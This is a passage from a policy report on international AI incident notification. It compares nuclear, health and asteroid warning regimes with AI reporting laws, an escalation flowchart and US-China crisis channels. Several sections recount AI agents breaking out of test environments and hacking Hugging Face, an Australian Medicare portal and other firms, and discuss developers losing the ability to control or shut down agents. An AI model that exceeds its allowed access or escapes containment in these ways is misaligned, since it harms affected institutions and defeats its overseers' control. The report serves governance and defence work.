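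In each of these cases, the government could conceal what had happened because it controlled the site, the samples and most of the witnesses. It also had reasons to keep quiet, since an admission could bring blame, lost trade or questions about a secret installation. The events were exposed by evidence the government did not control. Wind carried radioactive particles to Sweden in 1986 and to dozens of laboratories in 2017. Evidence of the outbreak in Wuhan got out through leaked documents, a mailing list and an infected airline passenger.

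Measurements abroad showed that something had happened, but they didn't replace the source state's cooperation. Scientists could trace the ruthenium to a region but could not say what had gone wrong there. The health regulations worked better, even though China replied late, because WHO could ask a question that China was obliged to answer.

### What AI reporting laws require

AI law has so far concentrated on reports from companies to regulators. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report incidents in which agents break out of their test environments, so the duty depends largely on individual US states. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness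 in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) and *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (ALLAI, 2025) explain how these deadlines vary with the severity of the incident.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Harm or event required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment |
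| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, same models) | As above | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As above, with cybersecurity breaches named separately |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days as a rule, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Serious incident |
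| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Death or injury after theft of a model's weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer by the model |
| New York's RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | New York State authorities | 72 hours | Essentially as in California |
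| Illinois's SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Illinois State authorities | 72 hours | Essentially as in California |
| Australia (accepted recommendation, not yet law) | The Australian government | Not set | Not set; misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents are to be considered |

Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting period. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This is similar to the nuclear convention's sequence of a quick notice followed by details, although the convention requires the first notice immediately.

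Australia has agreed only to consider mandatory AI safety reporting, though some headlines overstated this, such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date. A firmer rule may follow soon. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Albanese said that national standards due by the end of the year would mandate a proper way to notify the government, and companies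 that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

Existing laws covered few of the events of 2026. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout has clearly met the reporting threshold in the American state laws. Californian officials said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below their state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief recommends that reporting laws cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The events of 2026 support this recommendation, since the Medicare agent was internal and did no physical harm.

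OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but it is unclear whether it had to. The attack caused no obvious harm of the kinds the AI Act lists. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. At that stage, the Commission had only requested information and had not established a breach of the Act, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

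None of these rules obliges a government to warn a state outside the EU. Within the Union, the AI Act comes close to creating a duty between states. A developer of a high-risk system reports to the country where the incident occurred, and that country's authority must inform the Commission immediately. The Act permits, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements. California's emergency office may, but need not, pass a report to the federal government, which would normally be the party to any treaty. The Australian proposal concerns what companies tell Australia. China's guidance for generative AI services, which Zhang and colleagues describe, sorts security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity for domestic response.

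Even if all these laws had been in force in June and OpenAI had fully complied with them, the Australian government would probably not have heard any sooner.

### The case for an interstate duty

The argument for a duty between states has six premises:

1. An AI system that a company runs in one country can harm people or institutions in another.
2. A state that hears of the danger in time can reduce the harm.
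3. The developer or its host state often knows before the affected state does.
4. Those who know have reasons to wait or to keep quiet.
5. Domestic reporting laws do not carry the warning across the border.
6. A warning costs the host state little compared with the harm that it can prevent.

If all six hold, states have good reason to promise one another warnings, and to do so before anyone knows which of them will be the host and which the victim.

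The incidents of 2026 support the first two premises, though only for modest harm. Services Australia could have fixed its portal in June if someone had told it about the flaw. The long delays in Manifold's ledger give the fourth premise some support, although part of that time may have passed before anyone noticed. In a clearer example from Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The comparison of laws establishes the fifth premise.

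The third premise needs an amendment, because a host state can only warn others about incidents it knows of. In the Medicare case the company knew, but nothing in the public record shows that the American government did. A duty to warn other states therefore depends on a domestic duty to report incidents to the government. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that American developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. However, the proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would have missed the Medicare agent. The American government would also need a deadline for warning other states. Otherwise the report could sit in an agency, as it did in Australia.

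The sixth premise is the weakest. A notice may reveal an unpatched flaw, a trade secret or the capabilities of an unreleased model, and the recipient may be a rival. The nuclear convention deals with secrecy in part by letting a state supply details in confidence, and an AI notice could also be brief. The host state could write, "An agent under our jurisdiction entered this server on this date through a flaw in this program," which would reveal little about the model but tell the recipient where to look. If the intrusion is already over, sending such a notice seems to do the host state little harm. The harm is greater if the state's intelligence services want to keep using the same flaw, and a government in that position might well stay silent despite any agreement it had signed.

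Australia could oblige foreign developers to report to it directly, without going through their governments, and OpenAI has welcomed the idea. Direct reports would be faster, and a host government could not block them. But they suit rich countries where developers want to do business. Paraguay has much less leverage over a company with no staff or assets there, and developers would face different forms and thresholds in every country. It seems best to require the company to warn the affected state and the host government to make sure that a competent authority there has received the warning.

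### No plume to measure

The most serious doubt is about enforcement. The Soviet Union admitted the accident because Sweden could measure it. A state that hides a reactor accident can expect its neighbours to detect it within days, so it gains little by breaking its promise. An AI incident releases nothing that drifts across a border. The affected state may never notice the intrusion, or may mistake it for ordinary crime. A duty to notify would then bind only governments that would have warned others anyway. The Medicare case strongly supports this objection, since Australia learned of the break-in only because the company wrote.

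Still, AI incidents leave evidence outside the developer's control. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, and outsiders reconstructed the agents' activity on the German-language wiki. This evidence is patchy and seldom identifies the system responsible. It resembles the first signs from Wuhan more than a radioactive cloud, so the health regulations are the better model. An international body with the WHO's powers could collect reports from victims, researchers and journalists, ask the host state about them and expect a first reply within 24 hours. A government takes a larger risk by lying in answer to a direct question than by saying nothing, because a single employee or log file can later prove the lie.

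States could also make AI incidents easier to trace. GovAI's brief recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions and rules on what data developers must preserve. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time the provider learns of it. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. If those experts also reported to an international body, a host state could no longer assume that it was the only government that knew about an incident.

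Warnings can also fail without deliberate concealment by governments, which the objection assumes is the main problem. In the Medicare case, the warning came late, was unclear and went to the wrong inbox. A duty with a deadline, a standard form and a telephone number would have helped with all three problems, even if no neighbour could have measured anything.

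## Deciding when an incident is an international emergency

A government that receives a warning has little time to decide whether to file it, pass it to specialists or call other governments. A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges a party to warn, escalate or act, so part of the decision is already made when the warning arrives.

A trigger can use a severity scale, which ranks how bad an event is. An escalation rule sets out when officials should pass a case to a higher or wider authority. A formal declaration is a decision by a named person or body that an emergency exists, and it usually brings powers, money or duties. When a river floods, "the highest level in fifty years" is a reading on a severity scale, and "telephone the downstream country at three metres" is an escalation rule. The declaration comes when the downstream government announces an emergency and orders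 people out of their homes.

### Reactors, epidemics and asteroids

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale rates events only by severity. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990 so that officials could explain accidents to the public in common terms. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Raters consider the harm to people and the environment, the failure of barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers. Because lost safety layers count, a near miss can reach level 3, as a 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellòs plant did without releasing radioactivity into the surroundings.

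Under the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, the country where an accident happens rates its severity, and the rating creates no duty to respond. On the evening of 11 March 2011, hours after the tsunami, Japan's government declared a nuclear emergency at Fukushima and began to evacuate people near the plant. Its regulator rated the accident at level 4 the next day, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 only on 12 April. If the evacuation had depended on the rating, it would have been based on a figure that was far too low. A similar scale for AI incidents would help governments explain events to the public, but it would be a poor trigger for an emergency response because early ratings could also be too low.

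An escalation rule needs questions that an official can answer on the first day. The International Health Regulations put theirs in Annex 2. A government must always notify WHO of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, its officials ask four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
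- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yes answers oblige the government to notify. An unfamiliar disease that may spread therefore qualifies before anyone knows how deadly it is.

States notify WHO of possible emergencies, but only its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the state concerned and a committee of outside experts. The state can object but has no veto. After a declaration, WHO can issue recommendations on matters such as travel and screening. These do not bind governments, and they lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. For COVID-19, the committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, when fewer than a hundred cases were known outside China. Many governments did little until 11 March,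 when WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force in the regulations at the time.

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, in force since September 2025 for the states that accepted them, define a "pandemic emergency" as a higher tier of health emergency. A communicable disease must have done, or be at high risk of doing, all of the following to qualify: spread widely to and within several states, exceed the capacity of their health systems, and cause substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies. The WHO Director-General can therefore declare the top tier before most of the damage has happened, if the risk is high.

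Astronomers have done the most to define their triggers numerically. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth. Space agencies start planning deflection missions at the same probability if the object is larger than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. The network recommends preparations on the ground only when an object larger than 20 metres has more than a 10 per cent chance of hitting within 20 years.

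A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, about 40 to 90 metres across, on 27 December 2024. The estimated chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 per cent in late January, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning on 29 January 2025. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, then fell to a few thousandths of 1 per cent within a week.

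The rise in the estimated probability of impact was correct. Early observations leave a wide band of places where the asteroid might be on the day. Further observations narrow the band, and as long as Earth lies inside it, Earth takes up a growing share of it. The probability therefore rises until the band no longer includes Earth, then drops sharply. The alarm took up some telescope time and led to a few meetings and several weeks of headlines, but no more, because a 1 per cent chance obliged people only to observe and plan.

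### Eight criteria for AI

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a full rule for deciding when to escalate an AI incident. The rule is a flowchart of eight criteria, chosen from 27 candidates, with three possible outcomes. "Escalate" mobilises other countries, "alert" gives them information or support, and "discard" means that no international response follows. The team's later paper on stress-testing focuses on how the rule performs.

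| Criterion | What assessors ask | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was an AI system in the causal chain, and how confident are we? | Yes: continue. No, with medium or high confidence: discard. Low confidence: keep the case for now and gather evidence |
| 2. Scope | Do the rules exclude this domain, for example military use? | The framework excludes no domain, so continue |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a model that would greatly assist misuse, with containment unconfirmed? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or network of agents? | Any yes: escalate at once, even without harm |
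| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with an earlier incident or near miss, and did a related one occur within about 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the type of cause? | Both yes: assess the whole cluster. Otherwise: assess the incident alone |
| 5a. Type of harm | Has there been physical harm, damage to infrastructure, property or the environment, financial loss, toxic content, unequal treatment, or harm to rights, democratic norms or privacy? | Yes: go to 5b. No: go to 6 |
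| 5b. Severity | Has any one type of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? | Yes: escalate. No: go to 6 |
| 6. Spread | Has confirmed harm occurred in two or more jurisdictions? Is harm still spreading across borders? Does stopping it require action abroad, is it irreversible, and can the affected country cope? | Harm in two jurisdictions: escalate. Spreading across borders: escalate if it is irreversible or needs action abroad, otherwise alert. Not spreading: go to 7 |
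| 7. Permanence | Is part of the harm irreversible, with consequences for other jurisdictions? | Both yes: escalate. Otherwise: go to 8 |
| 8. Near miss | Would the averted event have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? | Both yes: alert. Otherwise: discard |

Criterion 3 corresponds to the list of diseases that governments must always report. Gomez and colleagues give three reasons for it: there is little time to intervene, severe and perhaps irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. For example, a developer may know that thieves have copied a model but not what they do with it.

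For criterion 4, the window is 30 days if incidents share a technical cause, meaning they involve the same model, training data or software framework. It is 60 days if they share a way of deploying AI or a group of users, and 90 days if different models show the same behaviour, because such patterns take longer to surface.

Under criterion 7, assessors consider four layers in turn: whether someone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the effects on society. They give each layer a score *D* from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for every later layer. In the first hours, assessors use the highest *D* consistent with the first reports and revise it later. The reasoning comes from environmental economics. When harm may be permanent and more information is coming, keeping options open has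 a value of its own, which is lost if assessors give the all-clear too early.

Criterion 6 has an obvious gap because confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation, however slight the harm. One person's modest loss in Norway and another's in Peru would mobilise governments. The written decision rule also does not use the answer about the affected country's capacity. Gomez and colleagues want countries to report on their capacity in advance, as the 196 parties to the health regulations do each year.

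### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues ran ten documented incidents through the flowchart. Five of them escalated:

- Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries.
- Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent, children among them, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour.
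- Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm.
- Russia's military intelligence agency funded a campaign of AI-generated fake news.
- A network of more than 280 websites with links to the same agency published propaganda meant to end up in the training data of AI models.

Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers found an exposed database containing around 1.5 million access tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. The company secured the database within hours. In the other, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer.

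The remaining three incidents failed the test. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin had no established link to AI. Israel's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza was military. OpenAI allegedly failed to alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada, but the researchers judged AI to be a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it.

Two of the three discards do not follow from the written criteria. Criterion 2 does not exclude any domain, so the military case should have continued, and its estimated severity of 5 would have led to escalation. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether AI had played a part, and under criterion 1, assessors should keep such a case while they gather evidence. Applying the criteria as written would produce six escalations, two alerts, one discard and one case on hold. Officials will probably depart from the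 flowchart in an emergency, since its designers did so without that pressure.

The severity scale had problems too. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the Grok images nor the chatbot cases reached level 4 for any single type of harm, and that both escalated because they crossed borders. But their appendix puts the chatbot cases at level 4. The scale also has no adjustment for child victims.

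The team blames four features of existing rules for missed incidents:

- Most rules, including California's on stolen weights, require confirmed harm, which a developer usually cannot see.
- They assess incidents one at a time. Each Grok image might rate level 2 or 3, while millions of them together reach level 4 or 5.
- They use legal terms that nobody can test under time pressure, such as the AI Act's "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The remedy is to agree beforehand on measurable signs.
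- They expect separate events, and so miss standing conditions such as the chatbot cases.

Better triggers would solve only part of this problem, because someone must also have the data to apply them. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that intelligence services and journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems.

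All four features concern incidents that a rule would miss. The researchers chose serious or puzzling cases, so the test provides almost no evidence about false alarms. Testing the flowchart on a few dozen ordinary chatbot errors and contained break-ins would show how often it leads to escalation without good reason.

### Medicare and Hugging Face, question by question

The researchers wrote the criteria before the events of 2026, so those events are a fairer test of them. The table gives the most plausible answers and the earliest day someone could have given them.

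| Criterion | Hugging Face (attack of 11–13 July) | Medicare portal (breach of 19 June) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Yes: Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Yes: OpenAI by 12 August, Services Australia on 11 September |
| 2. Scope | In scope | In scope |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Open to dispute until 20 July, then no | No: OpenAI by 12 August |
| 4. Pattern | Probably yes: OpenAI by 12 August | Probably yes: OpenAI by 12 August |
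| 5a. Type of harm | Yes, privacy: 16 July | Slight, non-public files: OpenAI by 12 August |
| 5b. Severity | Unclear on 16 July, probably below level 4 after 27 July | Below level 4 by OpenAI's account of 10 September |
| 6. Spread | Attack over by 16 July, foreign harm still unclear on 29 July | No, if assessed alone |
| 7. Permanence | Nobody can recall copied data; foreign consequences not established | No known foreign consequences |
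| 8. Near miss | Arguably yes: 16 July | Arguably yes: OpenAI by 12 August |

The difficult question in the Hugging Face case is whether OpenAI, the developer, had a confirmed ability to stop its agents. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked the same day whether the attack had affected it. Three days later, OpenAI found signs of an intrusion in its own systems and began to revoke the credentials involved. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some more, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

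For those four days, the developer did not know that the agents were its own, so no developer had confirmed that it could stop them. Read literally, criterion 3 required immediate escalation on 16 July. Gomez and colleagues read it more loosely in their own test. They answered no for the coding agent, reasoning that its developer could still intervene, although nobody had identified the agent's operator or model.

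The literal reading is better, because an affected state should not have to assume that an unknown company has an unknown system under control. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the models seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. Escalating on 16 July would have proved unnecessary, since the attack was over, but asking every large developer to check its own agents might have identified the source sooner.

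The severity of the attack took longer to establish. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how Hugging Face's account changed. The company's notice of 16 July mentioned some internal datasets and credentials, and it was still checking whether customers were affected. Its reconstruction of 27 July added findings about customers' content, and later edits corrected the length of the attack and the description of the datasets. On 29 July, OpenAI was still checking with outside advisers what the agents had done to other organisations. An official needing a firm answer on severity would have waited at least eleven days after the first notice.

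If assessors treat the two incidents separately, both probably end as alerts under criterion 8. This depends partly on a judgement about what might have happened. The Medicare agent could have done more damage than it did, but it is unclear whether it could have reached anything as sensitive as patient records through the portal. The other half of the criterion is whether the same failure could occur elsewhere. It clearly could, since OpenAI's agents also reached other Australian government sites. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that Australia has ordered a check of all government systems for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit.

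The incidents escalate when assessed together, because a cluster with victims in the United States and Australia meets criterion 6. Only OpenAI could have connected them by 12 August, as outsiders had little information. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that, as of 24 July, neither company had given the exact date of the attack. The independent analysis by METR and Redwood covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it could not have revealed the June breach.

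The time windows are also confusing, because they could be measured in two ways. If a window runs from the start of one event to the start of the next, the two events fall well within the shortest one, since they began 22 days apart. If it runs back from the day of assessment, a shared technical cause would no longer have counted, because the attack had been over for 60 days when Services Australia read its email. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot reopen an expired window when new evidence links old incidents. They cite EU rules for banks as a precedent. Those rules group related incidents over six months, which suits events that companies discover late.

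Full mobilisation on 12 August would have been too much for two incidents whose known harm was modest. Requiring a minimum severity under criterion 6, perhaps level 3, would prevent this. An alert that day would have been right, and would have warned Australia a month earlier.

### Too late or too often

An emergency trigger that requires confirmed harm tends to come late. When WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an international emergency on 8 August 2014, the disease had killed almost a thousand people, and Médecins Sans Frontières had called the epidemic out of control in June. WHO had moved much faster on H1N1 influenza in 2009, declaring an emergency in April and a pandemic in June. But the virus proved milder than officials had feared, governments were left with vaccine they did not need, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger.

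Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. When emergencies are rare, even a good trigger produces mostly false alarms. Suppose governments receive 1,000 reports of AI incidents in a year, and five are real emergencies. A trigger that catches four of the five and fires wrongly on only 2 per cent of the rest would raise about 24 alarms, 20 of them false.

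Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm obliges people to do. If a response does harm *C* and would prevent harm *H* in a real emergency, it is worthwhile when the probability of an emergency is greater than *C* divided by *H*. In the example, each alarm has a one-in-six chance of being real. A telephone call and a request to preserve logs might do a thousandth of the harm they could prevent, so governments should do both after every alarm. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks rely on might do a third as much harm as it could prevent, so a one-in-six chance would not justify it.

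The asteroid thresholds tie less demanding measures to weak evidence and reserve more demanding ones for strong evidence, and an AI pact could do the same. It could not copy the numbers, because there is no orbit from which to calculate that a rogue agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If a developer could not confirm that it controlled its agents, governments would call each other within hours. A declaration of emergency, with duties to help or to shut a system down, would require evidence of severe harm or a high risk of it, as the new pandemic tier does. The declaration should also lapse unless someone renews it, so that officials can act early without committing themselves for long.

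The host state should not be the only one to decide whether an incident is an international emergency. Japan rated the Fukushima accident too low for a month, and a government whose leading company has caused the emergency has more reason than most to delay declaring it. WHO's arrangement is better, since the Director-General must consult the affected government but can overrule it. No international body has the standing to make such a decision for AI, so a pact might have to begin by letting any affected state call a meeting where the parties decide.

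Experiments suggest that the exact wording of a trigger matters less than whether everyone knows where it lies. Mengesha cites a series of laboratory games about climate change in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where disaster would begin. In the best known of these, published by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in 2012, members of ten-person groups could each pay into a common fund, and everyone lost money if the total fell below a threshold. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew it was 150 tokens, but payments collapsed when they knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

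To see why, suppose that a disaster costs each of ten players €15 and a token costs €1. If the threshold is exactly 150 tokens and the others have paid 149, my token saves me €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more token lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to me. I therefore keep my euro, although the token would be worth €1.50 to the ten of us together. Mengesha extends the finding to uncertainty about the consequences of a disaster, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that this uncertainty made little difference as long as players knew the threshold.

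Nobody knows how capable an AI agent must be, or how many copies must be running, before governments can no longer contain it. States are therefore like the players who knew only a range for the threshold, and each may be tempted to leave precautions to the others. The parties to a pact can agree on a line without knowing the true threshold, and make it obvious when one of them fails to act once that line is reached. This gives them a weaker incentive than knowing the true threshold would, because crossing an agreed line does not by itself cause disaster. However, the players were strangers risking small sums, and governments that deal with one another for decades may cooperate more readily.

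Mengesha proposes a registry to reduce uncertainty about what others will do. A public authority would describe a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Those that failed to act when their trigger was met could forfeit a bond. A bond between states is hard to imagine, but the plans alone would be useful. If Australia had known in advance that OpenAI would investigate for weeks before telling anyone, it could have objected before the breach.

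## Direct lines between rival governments

Governments set up crisis channels in advance so that particular officials can reach each other quickly in an emergency. A channel may be a telephone, a text link or a pair of offices staffed overnight. It makes a warning possible but, unlike a duty to notify, does not require one. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. The two armies have had a hotline for decades, but India reportedly did not use it. India acknowledged the accident in a press statement two days later.

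Rivals need direct lines more than allies do, because they talk less and are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. For AI, the obvious pair is the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. The United States and the Soviet Union spent 25 years building arrangements that included much more than a hotline.

### From the hotline to the risk reduction centers

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach the White House in readable form. The Soviet ambassador later recalled that a Western Union messenger came by bicycle to collect his coded telegrams. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed on a direct line, which opened on 30 August.

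The Washington-Moscow hotline used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Text left a record, gave translators time and spared leaders from having to reply immediately. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, often passages of literature, so that they would notice a fault quickly. Neither side was obliged to use the line in a crisis.

American and Soviet leaders first used the Moscow–Washington hotline in earnest during the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Soviet officers might have concluded that America was joining the war, so President Lyndon Johnson wrote to Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. The message was more useful than a bare assurance because the Soviet navy could watch the planes and see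 whether he had told the truth.

A duty to warn came with the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the two governments signed on 30 September 1971. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of three kinds of event, if they could create a risk of nuclear war:

- an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation;
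- the detection of unidentified objects by its missile warning systems;
- signs of interference with those systems or with their communications.

The side whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side must announce in advance any launch that will send a missile beyond its territory toward the other. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must try to reduce the chance that the other will misread its actions, and either may ask for information. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

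Two of these provisions would suit AI well. The agreement covers "unexplained" incidents, so a government can call before it knows the cause. The clauses on unidentified objects and interference also require the side that notices something odd to report it, even if the cause lies elsewhere. In the Hugging Face case, such a report from the victim to the likely source could have shortened the four days of separate investigations. But the agreement has the same weakness as the nuclear accident convention, because each government judges for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report.

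In September 1987 the two governments agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following spring in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Permanent staff work around the clock to handle routine notices, beginning with missile launches, while leaders use the hotline in a crisis. The notices follow standard formats, with a place for each required fact, so a duty officer can translate one quickly and see what is missing. Between 2011 and early 2023, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, a treaty that limited their nuclear weapons. Russia then suspended its participation but said it would keep announcing missile launches.

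The centers are also the closest precedent for an AI channel, because in 2013 the two presidents extended the centers' work to serious cyber incidents. According to press reports, the Obama administration used this arrangement on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The warning arrived within the day, but Russia kept denying any interference, and the centers had no way to establish who was right.

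A notice must also reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket launch, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. When they saw the rocket, the alarm went as far as President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. The email about the Medicare portal also failed to reach the people who needed it, though much less was at stake.

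### The American and Chinese military lines

The United States and China have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. China has several times declined to talk when the United States most wanted to:

- On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island. For hours, Chinese officials did not take American calls.
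- On 5 August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between military commanders and two other regular defence meetings.
- On 4 February 2023, an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused.

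The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. The countries' top officers spoke that December, more than sixteen months after the suspension.

The problems with crisis lines between the United States and China have been political rather than technical. Chinese officials have long argued that the lines encourage American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast by making it safer. Analysts add that Chinese officers are not allowed to speak for their country until the party leadership has settled its position, which takes time in a crisis. China also suspends talks to express displeasure. An AI channel would face all three problems, though the first argument applies less because China has no interest in making accidents caused by American AI agents more dangerous to itself.

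### The AI incident channel of 2026

The idea of an emergency line for AI goes back at least to November 2023, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security advisor, said that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals for limits as a trap.

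According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an official of the National Security Council and an acting State Department envoy led the American side in the 2024 talks. Neither the dialogue nor the envoy's post survived the change of government in Washington. The nuclear centers have outlasted the Soviet Union, probably in part because they have permanent staff and a daily task. The 2024 talks may have contributed to one lasting result. Later that year, in November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

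The Trump administration took up the idea of a channel in May 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems had alarmed both the US and Chinese governments. By September, the subject had become part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that month's economic consultations.

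The US and Chinese governments each published an account of Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The fact sheet also states that the next exchange "will occur by November 2026" and that the countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has almost the same wording but uses "AI" throughout and places the next exchange "in November 2026".

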